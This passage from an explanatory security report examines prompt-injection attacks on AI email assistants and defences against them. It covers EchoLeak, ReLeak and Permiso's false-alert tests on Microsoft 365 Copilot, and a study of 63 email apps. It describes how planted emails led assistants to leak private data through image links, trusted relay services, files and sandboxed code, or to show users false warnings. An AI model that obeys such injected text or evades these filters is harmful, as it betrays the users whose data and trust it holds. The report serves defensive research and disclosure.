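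Maria could also get past the refusal by naming the source, as in "pay invoice 1042 to the account in the supplier's email." ROPE could then accept an account number from the supplier's authenticated address but not from the attacker's. It would also accept a false number sent from the supplier's mailbox after a compromise, or contained in text the supplier had forwarded, because its guarantee assumes that the named source wrote everything in the message. For bank details, a company should therefore set a strict default that no request can loosen.

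### Use in products

Microsoft now offers developers this kind of control. Its *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced in May that FIDES was available in Agent Framework, the company's software for building AI agents. Each piece of content carries integrity and confidentiality labels, which the software updates through tool calls. *Information flow control moving toward secure autonomous agents*, also from Microsoft, describes prototypes for GitHub Copilot CLI, a coding agent, and for the Model Context Protocol, a standard way to connect agents to tools.

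Google Cloud's Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform takes a related approach, checking proposed tool calls against the user's intent and rules written in plain language, according to UMass Amherst's *Bagdasarian's Contextual Agent Security Adopted in Google Cloud Gemini Enterprise*. Such rules are easier to write than label policies, but they don't offer the same guarantee because interpreting them requires judgement.

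A company that adopts FIDES still has to decide how to label its mail, files and supplier register, and what each label permits. *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents* (2026) notes that the guarantees of both CaMeL and FIDES depend on policies that someone has to supply.

### Wrong labels

Costa and colleagues labelled a field as untrusted if any attack in AgentDojo used it, so they knew in advance where the attacks would be. A company has to guess where attacks will appear. If it trusts everything in SharePoint, an attacker's document that Anna saved there will pass the checks, but if it distrusts every document an outsider might have touched, the assistant will refuse much more legitimate work.

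Correct labels don't stop every leak either. FIDES controls direct flows of data, but not what an outsider can infer from the assistant's actions. If the assistant accepts a meeting only when Maria is free, the reply reveals something about her calendar.

### When the steps depend on an email

Some tasks can't be planned without reading the mail. *APEX* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to pay Alice but doesn't provide her account number. The user has authorised the payment, even though it depends on data the agent must retrieve. Code that refused every action influenced by an email would block such requests.

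FIDES can handle some of these tasks by limiting the answers the planner receives. Suppose the task is to add a meeting to Maria's calendar if someone has requested one. The planner queries the quarantined model about whether there is a request and receives only a yes or no. Another query then extracts the date and time into a variable for the calendar tool to use, and the planner never reads the email.

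This doesn't work for "do what Anna's email asks", because the planner can't list the possible requests in advance. About 44% of AgentDojo's banking tasks depend on retrieved content in some way, and FIDES often failed on them because reading a file of instructions made the context untrusted.

Prudentia can ask the user to endorse an email, and it treats the text as trusted if they do. If the email lists ten jobs, the user answers one question instead of approving ten actions. But the endorsement covers the whole email, including any text the user hasn't seen, so approving a list of the ten proposed actions would be safer.

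Prudentia's security results also assume that the user refuses every malicious action. The studies by Yan and Anthropic suggest that many users wouldn't. Prompting them less often may not fix this. Yan had a third group set rules in advance for four kinds of action, which reduced the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9. Its members approved 66.8% of the out-of-scope actions they were asked about, a higher share than in either of the other groups. The comparison is imperfect because Yan recruited some of the third group later, and its members saw only the actions that their own rules referred to them. Still, the result is a reason to block the most dangerous actions outright, such as paying an account that isn't in the register, and to require a change to the register first.

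### False information in a permitted answer

The assistant can answer Maria's original question just by writing text, and Costa and colleagues don't apply their policies to answers. If she then pays the attacker's account herself, there is no tool call for the code to block.

Of the 51 attacks that got past ROPE, 23 only changed what the agent told the user, for example by making it recommend a particular hotel. Another 21 put harmful content into an otherwise allowed action, such as a phishing link in a message to a colleague whom the user had named. In the remaining 7, the user had let a sensitive value depend entirely on content that an attacker could write.

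Labels can still help if the software shows them to Maria. It could display a warning next to the account number that the number came from an external email and doesn't match the supplier register. Code can generate this warning from the labels and the register, so the attacker's email can't suppress it by manipulating the model.

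## What attacks and tests on deployed email assistants show

Most of the tests described so far used simulated mailboxes. Researchers have also attacked assistants that people use at work, where an injection has to get past several controls in a row. Microsoft 365 Copilot has received the most attention, and the published accounts show where each control failed.

### EchoLeak, control by control

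In January 2025, researchers at Aim Labs, part of Aim Security, built an attack on Copilot called EchoLeak and reported it privately to Microsoft. The attacker sends an employee one email containing instructions for Copilot. When the employee later asks Copilot about something internal, Copilot retrieves the email along with the company's material. It then follows the attacker's instructions and puts private data into a web address in its answer. The employee's software requests that address automatically, which delivers the data to the attacker.

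Reddy and Gujral describe three controls that should have prevented this.

| Control | What it was meant to stop | What it missed |
|---|---|---|
| Injection classifier | Emails with instructions for an AI | An email that read like a request to a person |
| Link removal | Links to outside websites in Copilot's answers | Another standard way of writing the same link |
| List of approved servers | Images loaded from unknown servers | A Microsoft Teams service on the list that would fetch other addresses on request |

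An attack that got past only the first two controls would still have needed the employee to click the link. Using an image removed that step. The list of approved servers blocked images from the attacker's own server, but the Teams service was on the list and passed the request on.

Link removal and the approved list failed because their rules had gaps. Both are ordinary code, so persuasive wording in the email had no effect on them.

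Microsoft began fixing the flaw in the spring and finished in May 2025. It made the changes on its own servers, so customers didn't have to do anything. Aim Labs published its research on June 11. According to Reddy and Gujral, Microsoft's changes included removing the links and images in question from incoming external mail. SiliconANGLE (2025) reports that Microsoft had found no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw.

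Aim Labs called EchoLeak the first zero-click AI vulnerability. Willison described it as an extended variant of attacks that researchers had already demonstrated in a dozen products.

### LLM scope violation

Aim Labs also coined the term "LLM scope violation" for what happened in EchoLeak. In such a violation, an outsider's text makes a language model use data the outsider has no right to see and pass that data across a boundary it should not cross. Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* reports that the attack could extract anything in Copilot's context.

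Every component in EchoLeak stayed within its own permissions, so an access check on any single step would have passed. Copilot was allowed to read the email, and it was allowed to read the employee's files because the employee could. The display software was allowed to contact the Teams service. Detecting the violation required comparing the origin of the instruction with the data it reached, which Copilot did not do. David C's "confused deputy" describes the same problem.

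The term covers leaks better than it covers deception, since no private data crosses a boundary when Maria's assistant reports the false account number.

### ReLeak, eighteen months later

*ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) describes three more zero-click attacks on Copilot, which Cato AI Labs disclosed on December 3, 2026. The work came from the same team, since Cato Networks had bought Aim Security in September 2025. *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026) explains that all three begin as EchoLeak did, with an email containing hidden instructions that sits unread until Copilot retrieves it to answer an ordinary work question. Nexo Causal's *ReLeak* (2026) adds that the victim didn't have to approve any permissions, so a careful user had no chance to refuse.

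Microsoft's protections against injection failed to block any of the three. The attacks differ in how the data got out.

| Way out | What happened | Date of patch |
|---|---|---|
| Image in the answer | Microsoft's Bing service fetched an image address that contained private data | November 15 |
| File created by Copilot | Microsoft's background processing followed a link saved in the file, which contained private data | November 11 |
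| Code run by Copilot | The code got around the restrictions on network access and sent the data directly | September 17 |

The image attack closely resembles EchoLeak. In both, a Microsoft service that the display software trusted made a request on the attacker's behalf. EchoLeak used Teams in 2025, and after Microsoft closed that route, the image attack used Bing in 2026.

The other two attacks used Copilot's ability to write files and run code. Copilot runs code in a sandbox, an isolated environment that is supposed to have no network connection. AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026) points out that Microsoft had documented this block on outgoing traffic, but the block failed. Microsoft rated the flaw critical and scored it 8.6 out of 10 on CVSS, the standard severity scale. Even a careful check of Copilot's answers for images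 and links would have missed both attacks.

Cato reported the three flaws between July 29 and August 20. Microsoft therefore took between four and seven weeks to fix the code flaw, and about 12 to 16 weeks to fix each of the other two. These fixes were also on Microsoft's servers. Cato says it knows of no case of anyone exploiting the flaws.

Cato concludes that "too little progress has been made" since EchoLeak. It sells AI security products, so it has a reason to say this, but the evidence supports part of the complaint. One classifier missed a disguised injection in 2025, and its successors missed three more in 2026. These few successful attacks don't show that Copilot was as easy to attack as before, because we don't know how many other attempts Microsoft's newer controls would have stopped.

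### Whether checking the sender would have helped

EchoLeak's attacker didn't need to impersonate anyone. Reddy and Gujral assume only that the email came from outside the company and reached the mailbox. An attacker could have sent it from their own domain, with valid SPF and DKIM results and a DMARC pass. No forged sender appears in the accounts of ReLeak either, and none of the three attacks required one.

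Other controls from earlier sections would have been more effective against these attacks. The table gives the likely results, inferred from how each attack worked, but nobody has tested these combinations.

| Control | EchoLeak | ReLeak, image | ReLeak, file | ReLeak, code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Require a DMARC pass | Doesn't stop it | Doesn't stop it | Doesn't stop it | Doesn't stop it |
| Keep all external email from Copilot | Stops it | Stops it | Stops it | Stops it |
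| Load no remote images in answers | Stops the zero-click version | Stops it | Doesn't stop it | Doesn't stop it |

Microsoft's rule for excluding external email was already in public preview when Cato reported ReLeak, but it would have helped only companies that had turned it on. Even then, all four attacks might still work if Anna forwarded the attacker's email to Maria.

Information-flow systems such as CaMeL and FIDES could stop a leak without excluding the email, but only if their policies also covered image requests, saved files and network access from code.

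An injection can also reach Copilot without arriving as an email. ThaiCERT's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Vulnerability Could Allow Data Theft Through a Link Click* (2026) describes SearchLeak, a flaw in Copilot's enterprise search that researchers disclosed in June 2026. The victim had to click a specially made link, which carried the injection into the search. The attack could expose emails, files and one-time login codes. The link pointed to a real Microsoft domain, so software that checks links by domain would have had trouble spotting it. A real domain did not guarantee that the link was safe, much as a verified sender does not guarantee that an email is safe.

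### False alerts in Copilot's summaries

Copilot can also do harm by showing the user a misleading answer. In *CO-PILOT, DISENGAGE AUTOPHISH*, published in March 2026, the security company Permiso tested whether an email could make Copilot add a false security warning with a link to its summary. The user only had to ask for a summary, and the attacker could hide the text added to the email from human readers.

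Permiso compared three places where people summarise email with Copilot:

| Where the user asks | Obvious injection in a short email | Longer, more natural email |
|---|---|---|
| Outlook's Summarize button | Copilot detected it and refused | Unpredictable: often a normal summary, sometimes with traces of the injection |
| Copilot pane in Outlook | Not reported separately | Usually ignored or refused, but Copilot complied in some email programs |
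| Copilot in Teams | Not reported separately | Most likely to give a normal summary with the attacker's text added |

The three versions of Copilot behaved differently on the same kind of email, although users see them as one product. A company that tested only the Outlook pane could have concluded that Copilot was fairly safe, while its employees read the same messages through Teams. As in Nguyen and colleagues' tests of coding tools, the result depended on the software around the model.

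Permiso argues that a false alert is more convincing in a summary than in the email itself, because employees have learned to distrust email but not the assistant. That is plausible, but Permiso didn't test it on users. It also doesn't report how many attempts it made, so we can't turn "most likely" into a success rate.

In some tests, Copilot also searched the user's recent Teams messages and put some of their content into the attacker's link. The data would leave only if the user clicked the link, so this attack was less serious than EchoLeak. But the alert gave the user a reason to click, and the link no longer looked like something a stranger had sent.

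Permiso reported the problem on January 23, 2026. Microsoft reproduced it within five days, began releasing fixes by February 17, and completed them on March 11. Permiso notes that another group, 0DIN, had demonstrated a similar false warning in Google's Gemini for Workspace, so the weakness is not limited to Microsoft.

Sender checks would again have made little difference, since the attacker only needed the user to receive an ordinary-looking message and have the assistant summarise it. They might make matters worse if the assistant showed a "verified sender" mark beside a summary the sender had manipulated.

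### Sixty-three email applications

A flaw in Copilot is weak evidence about other assistants. Wu and colleagues studied a much wider range. They searched GitHub and Hugging Face, two sites where developers share software and models, and found 104 candidate applications. They kept the 63 that could connect to a test mailbox and completed the required task. Fifty of these had both an official website or similar public page and a history of released versions, so most were more than abandoned demonstrations. But the selection favours software that researchers can download and run, so it can't represent the assistants built into large commercial email services.

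Wu and colleagues' attack exploits the fact that an email assistant also manages the mailbox. Many models now recognise older injections, which are instructions to abandon the current task and do something else. The attack emails instead contain a false technical notice about the state of the mailbox and present the attacker's goal as part of the repair. The model then carries out the harmful action because it treats the action as necessary for the user's request.

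They first tested this under controlled conditions, with four software frameworks for building assistants and six language models. They ran 20 trials for each model on each of four goals, or 480 in total. They ran the same number of trials for rival attacks.

| Attack | Success in 480 trials |
|---|---|
| Four older attacks built from templates | 4.58% to 8.13% |
| GCG, which searches for effective strings of tokens | 5.00% |
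| Email written by a language model that knew only the goal | 14.38% |
| Same, but in the style of a mail administrator | 22.50% |
| PAIR, in which a language model refines the email | 26.04% |
| TAP, a more extensive search of the same kind | 33.13% |
| Wu and colleagues' attack | 73.54% |

The attacks relied on more than an administrator's tone. Removing the false notice from the emails reduced the success rate to 23.13%. Removing only the explanation that linked the notice to the harmful action reduced it to 40.42%.

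The comparison is somewhat unfair to PAIR, TAP and GCG. These methods work best with feedback from the target system, but here the researchers tuned them on other models and then sent the finished emails. The ranking is still relevant to Maria, because her attacker would usually lack that feedback too, but it doesn't show how well these methods can perform at their best.

The attack succeeded 85% of the time with DeepSeek-V3.2 and 57.5% with Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most resistant of the six models. Making the assistant show the user false information worked in 79.17% of trials, more often than any other goal, probably because it required no risky tool. Sending phishing email worked least often, at 67.50%. These models are several generations old, and the system cards described earlier suggest that newer ones would resist more often, but nobody has published results for this attack on newer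 models.

### What "all 63" means

Wu and colleagues then attacked the 63 applications, using their own mailboxes and made-up billing records as the data to steal. They ran 378 tests pairing each application with each of six models on Gmail, and 492 pairing the applications with up to ten email services. The attack eventually succeeded in every test. The 63 tests that used Gmail with GPT-5.2 seem to be counted in both groups, so there would be 807 different tests rather than 870.

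The headline success rate was 100% because the researchers kept sending emails until one worked. The six-model tests took 696 emails to produce 378 successes, a rate of about 54% per email. In the controlled trials, the same goal had a success rate of 76.67%. The applications were harder to attack than the test setups, but they still offered little protection against someone willing to send a second or third email.

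Fifty-seven of the 63 applications could act without asking the user. The other six required confirmation for sensitive actions, so a real theft from one would also need the user's approval.

The researchers contacted 67 developers, including those of the four sets of building software. Twenty-two acknowledged the risk, and the reports led to 16 CVE numbers, the standard identifiers for known security flaws. But the flaws were still unfixed when the revised study appeared. Microsoft could repair Copilot for every customer at once from its own servers, whereas users of a small email application depend on its developer to respond and may then have to install the update.

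### Which defences worked against this attack

Wu and colleagues repeated the 480 trials with each of several defences.

| Defence | Attack success |
|---|---|
| None | 73.54% |
| Datamarking | 72.92% |
| Warning the model about instructions in email | 72.50% |
| Delimiters around the email | 72.29% |
| Language models that look for injections | 70.21% to 71.04% |
| Detector designed for false claims about the mailbox | 69.58% |
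| Warning the model about such claims | 60.63% |
| AlignmentCheck, which compares the assistant's reasoning and actions with the user's goal | 37.50% |
| Progent, which limits tools according to the user's task | 26.67% |
| EmailStateGuard, the researchers' own defence | 0% |

The first few rows are hard to reconcile with Nguyen and colleagues' tests, in which a plain warning greatly reduced attack success. The kind of attack probably explains most of the difference. A warning not to follow instructions in email helps when the model identifies the text as an instruction. In this attack, the model treats the text as a fact about the mailbox and seems to act on it. Even with a warning written for this kind of claim, the attack worked more than half the time.

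Four popular spam and phishing classifiers flagged only between 5.00% and 9.17% of 120 attack emails. They look for signs that an email is trying to deceive a person, but these emails were written for an assistant.

Progent and AlignmentCheck did better because they examine what the assistant is about to do. Both can still allow an action that fits the user's task when the reason for it is false.

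EmailStateGuard checks the reason itself, in two steps:

1. If an action depends on a claim about the mailbox, code asks the mail service over an authenticated connection whether the claim is true. If the service's records contradict the email, the guard blocks the action.
2. If the claim is true, the guard checks whether the tool, the recipient and the extent of the action suit both the problem and the user's request.

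The second step is necessary because someone can use a true claim to argue for a bad action. A full mailbox might justify deleting old newsletters, but not sending contracts to a stranger.

This attack never succeeded in 480 trials, but its true success rate could still be as high as about 0.8% at 95% confidence. More importantly, the researchers tested the guard only against their own attack, which depends on the kind of claim the guard checks. They didn't test emails designed to evade the guard or measure how often it blocked legitimate actions. The results also don't separate the two steps, so it is unclear how much checking with the mail service added to the limits on tools and recipients.

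The mail service can confirm whether a mailbox is full, but it has no record of the supplier's bank account. The account on Maria's invoice would have to be checked against the supplier register.

### Demonstrations and criminal use

EchoLeak, ReLeak, Permiso's tests and the study of 63 applications were all the work of researchers, which news reports sometimes obscure. The full headline of Fadilpašić's *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot* (2026) calls ReLeak a "campaign" aimed at stealing victims' data, although Cato's team built the attacks to report them. Reddy and Gujral also call EchoLeak a "real-world" exploit, meaning that it worked on a product in use.

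A victim of a successful attack of this kind would have little to notice. The EchoLeak email was written to keep Copilot from mentioning it in its answer, and the request carrying the data could reach the attacker's server from Microsoft's own machines, so a customer might see nothing unusual in its network records. The absence of known exploitation is reassuring, but that reassurance depends mostly on Microsoft's records and on how thoroughly someone searched them.

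The best evidence of criminal use in email is still the Barracuda sample and the invoice campaign that Sublime Security observed. Neither company showed that an assistant had acted on the hidden text or that anyone had lost money because of it.

The best large study of how common prompt injection is looked at web pages. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses for 3,963 typical phrases, such as commands to ignore earlier instructions, and reviewed the matches to remove tutorials and news articles. They confirmed injections on 9,676 pages, about one in 124,000. Two further sources brought the total to 15,387 injections on 11,722 pages.

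The researchers classed 8,894 of the injections as attempts to disrupt AI systems, typically by making them produce nonsense. They classed 4,093 as attempts to protect personal or copyrighted material from automated copying, 3,096 as attempts to expose bots, and only 13 as attempts to extract secrets or system prompts. An injection could belong to several groups. Many website owners evidently use injections to keep AI systems away, a motive that someone emailing Maria about an invoice wouldn't have.

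Khodayari and colleagues also tested 100 of the injections on 13 models asked to summarise the page. The models followed the injection in 81 of 5,200 runs (1.6%). The rate was 3.9% when software had converted the page to plain text and 1.1% when the model received the HTML, probably because the HTML showed that the injected text was hidden. Email assistants that convert messages to plain text also remove that information.

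None of these figures can be used as a rate for email, because the study didn't include mailboxes and people who write to a mailbox have different aims from people who run websites. The researchers also describe their count as a lower bound because their search depends on known phrases. It could miss the most worrying attacks, since an email like EchoLeak's, written as a normal business request, might contain none of those phrases.

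### Estimating the risk to a mailbox

The number of successful attacks a company should expect in a year is roughly

*n* × *r* × *s*

where *n* is the number of emails it receives that contain a serious injection, *r* is the share of these that its assistants retrieve, and *s* is the share of retrieved emails that achieve the attacker's goal. Wu and colleagues' trials estimate *s* for one attack on certain assistants. EchoLeak and ReLeak establish only that *s* was above zero for Copilot before the patches. No published study gives a reliable value of *n* for ordinary mailboxes.

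The missing number, how many attack emails a company receives, greatly affects how many successful attacks it should expect. Suppose assistants retrieve half of the attack emails and *s*, the share of retrieved attack emails that succeed, is 73.54%. A company that receives two attack emails a year should then expect about 0.7 successful attacks, while one that receives 200 should expect about 74. The harm from each attack also varies widely, from an odd sentence in a summary to a lost payment.

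A patch reduces *s* for the reported attack and perhaps for close variants, but its effect on the next attack is harder to judge. Måløy got his Word attack working again after each of Microsoft's two mitigations, and Cato found another trusted service to relay its image request. But many criminals rely on published methods, and an attacker who copies one will fail against a patched product.

Counting patched flaws is also a poor way to compare products. Copilot has a long list partly because it is widely used, several security companies study it, and Microsoft assigns public identifiers to flaws it has already fixed. By contrast, 45 of the 67 developers Wu and colleagues contacted had not acknowledged the problem. An application with no published flaws may be safer than Copilot, or researchers may not have tested it.

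Security companies' tests add a further bias, since companies have more reason to publicize a successful attack than a failed one. Cato and Permiso both sell protection for AI systems. Microsoft confirmed Permiso's finding and patched all the flaws, so there is little reason to doubt that the attacks worked. But readers rarely learn how many other attempts failed, and without that number they can't calculate a success rate.

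A large email provider could estimate *n* by examining a sample of incoming mail from customers who gave permission. A keyword search would miss disguised injections, and a more sensitive filter would flag many harmless messages, so people would have to review a lot of private correspondence. To estimate *r* and *s* as well, the provider would need records of which emails its assistant retrieved and what it did next.
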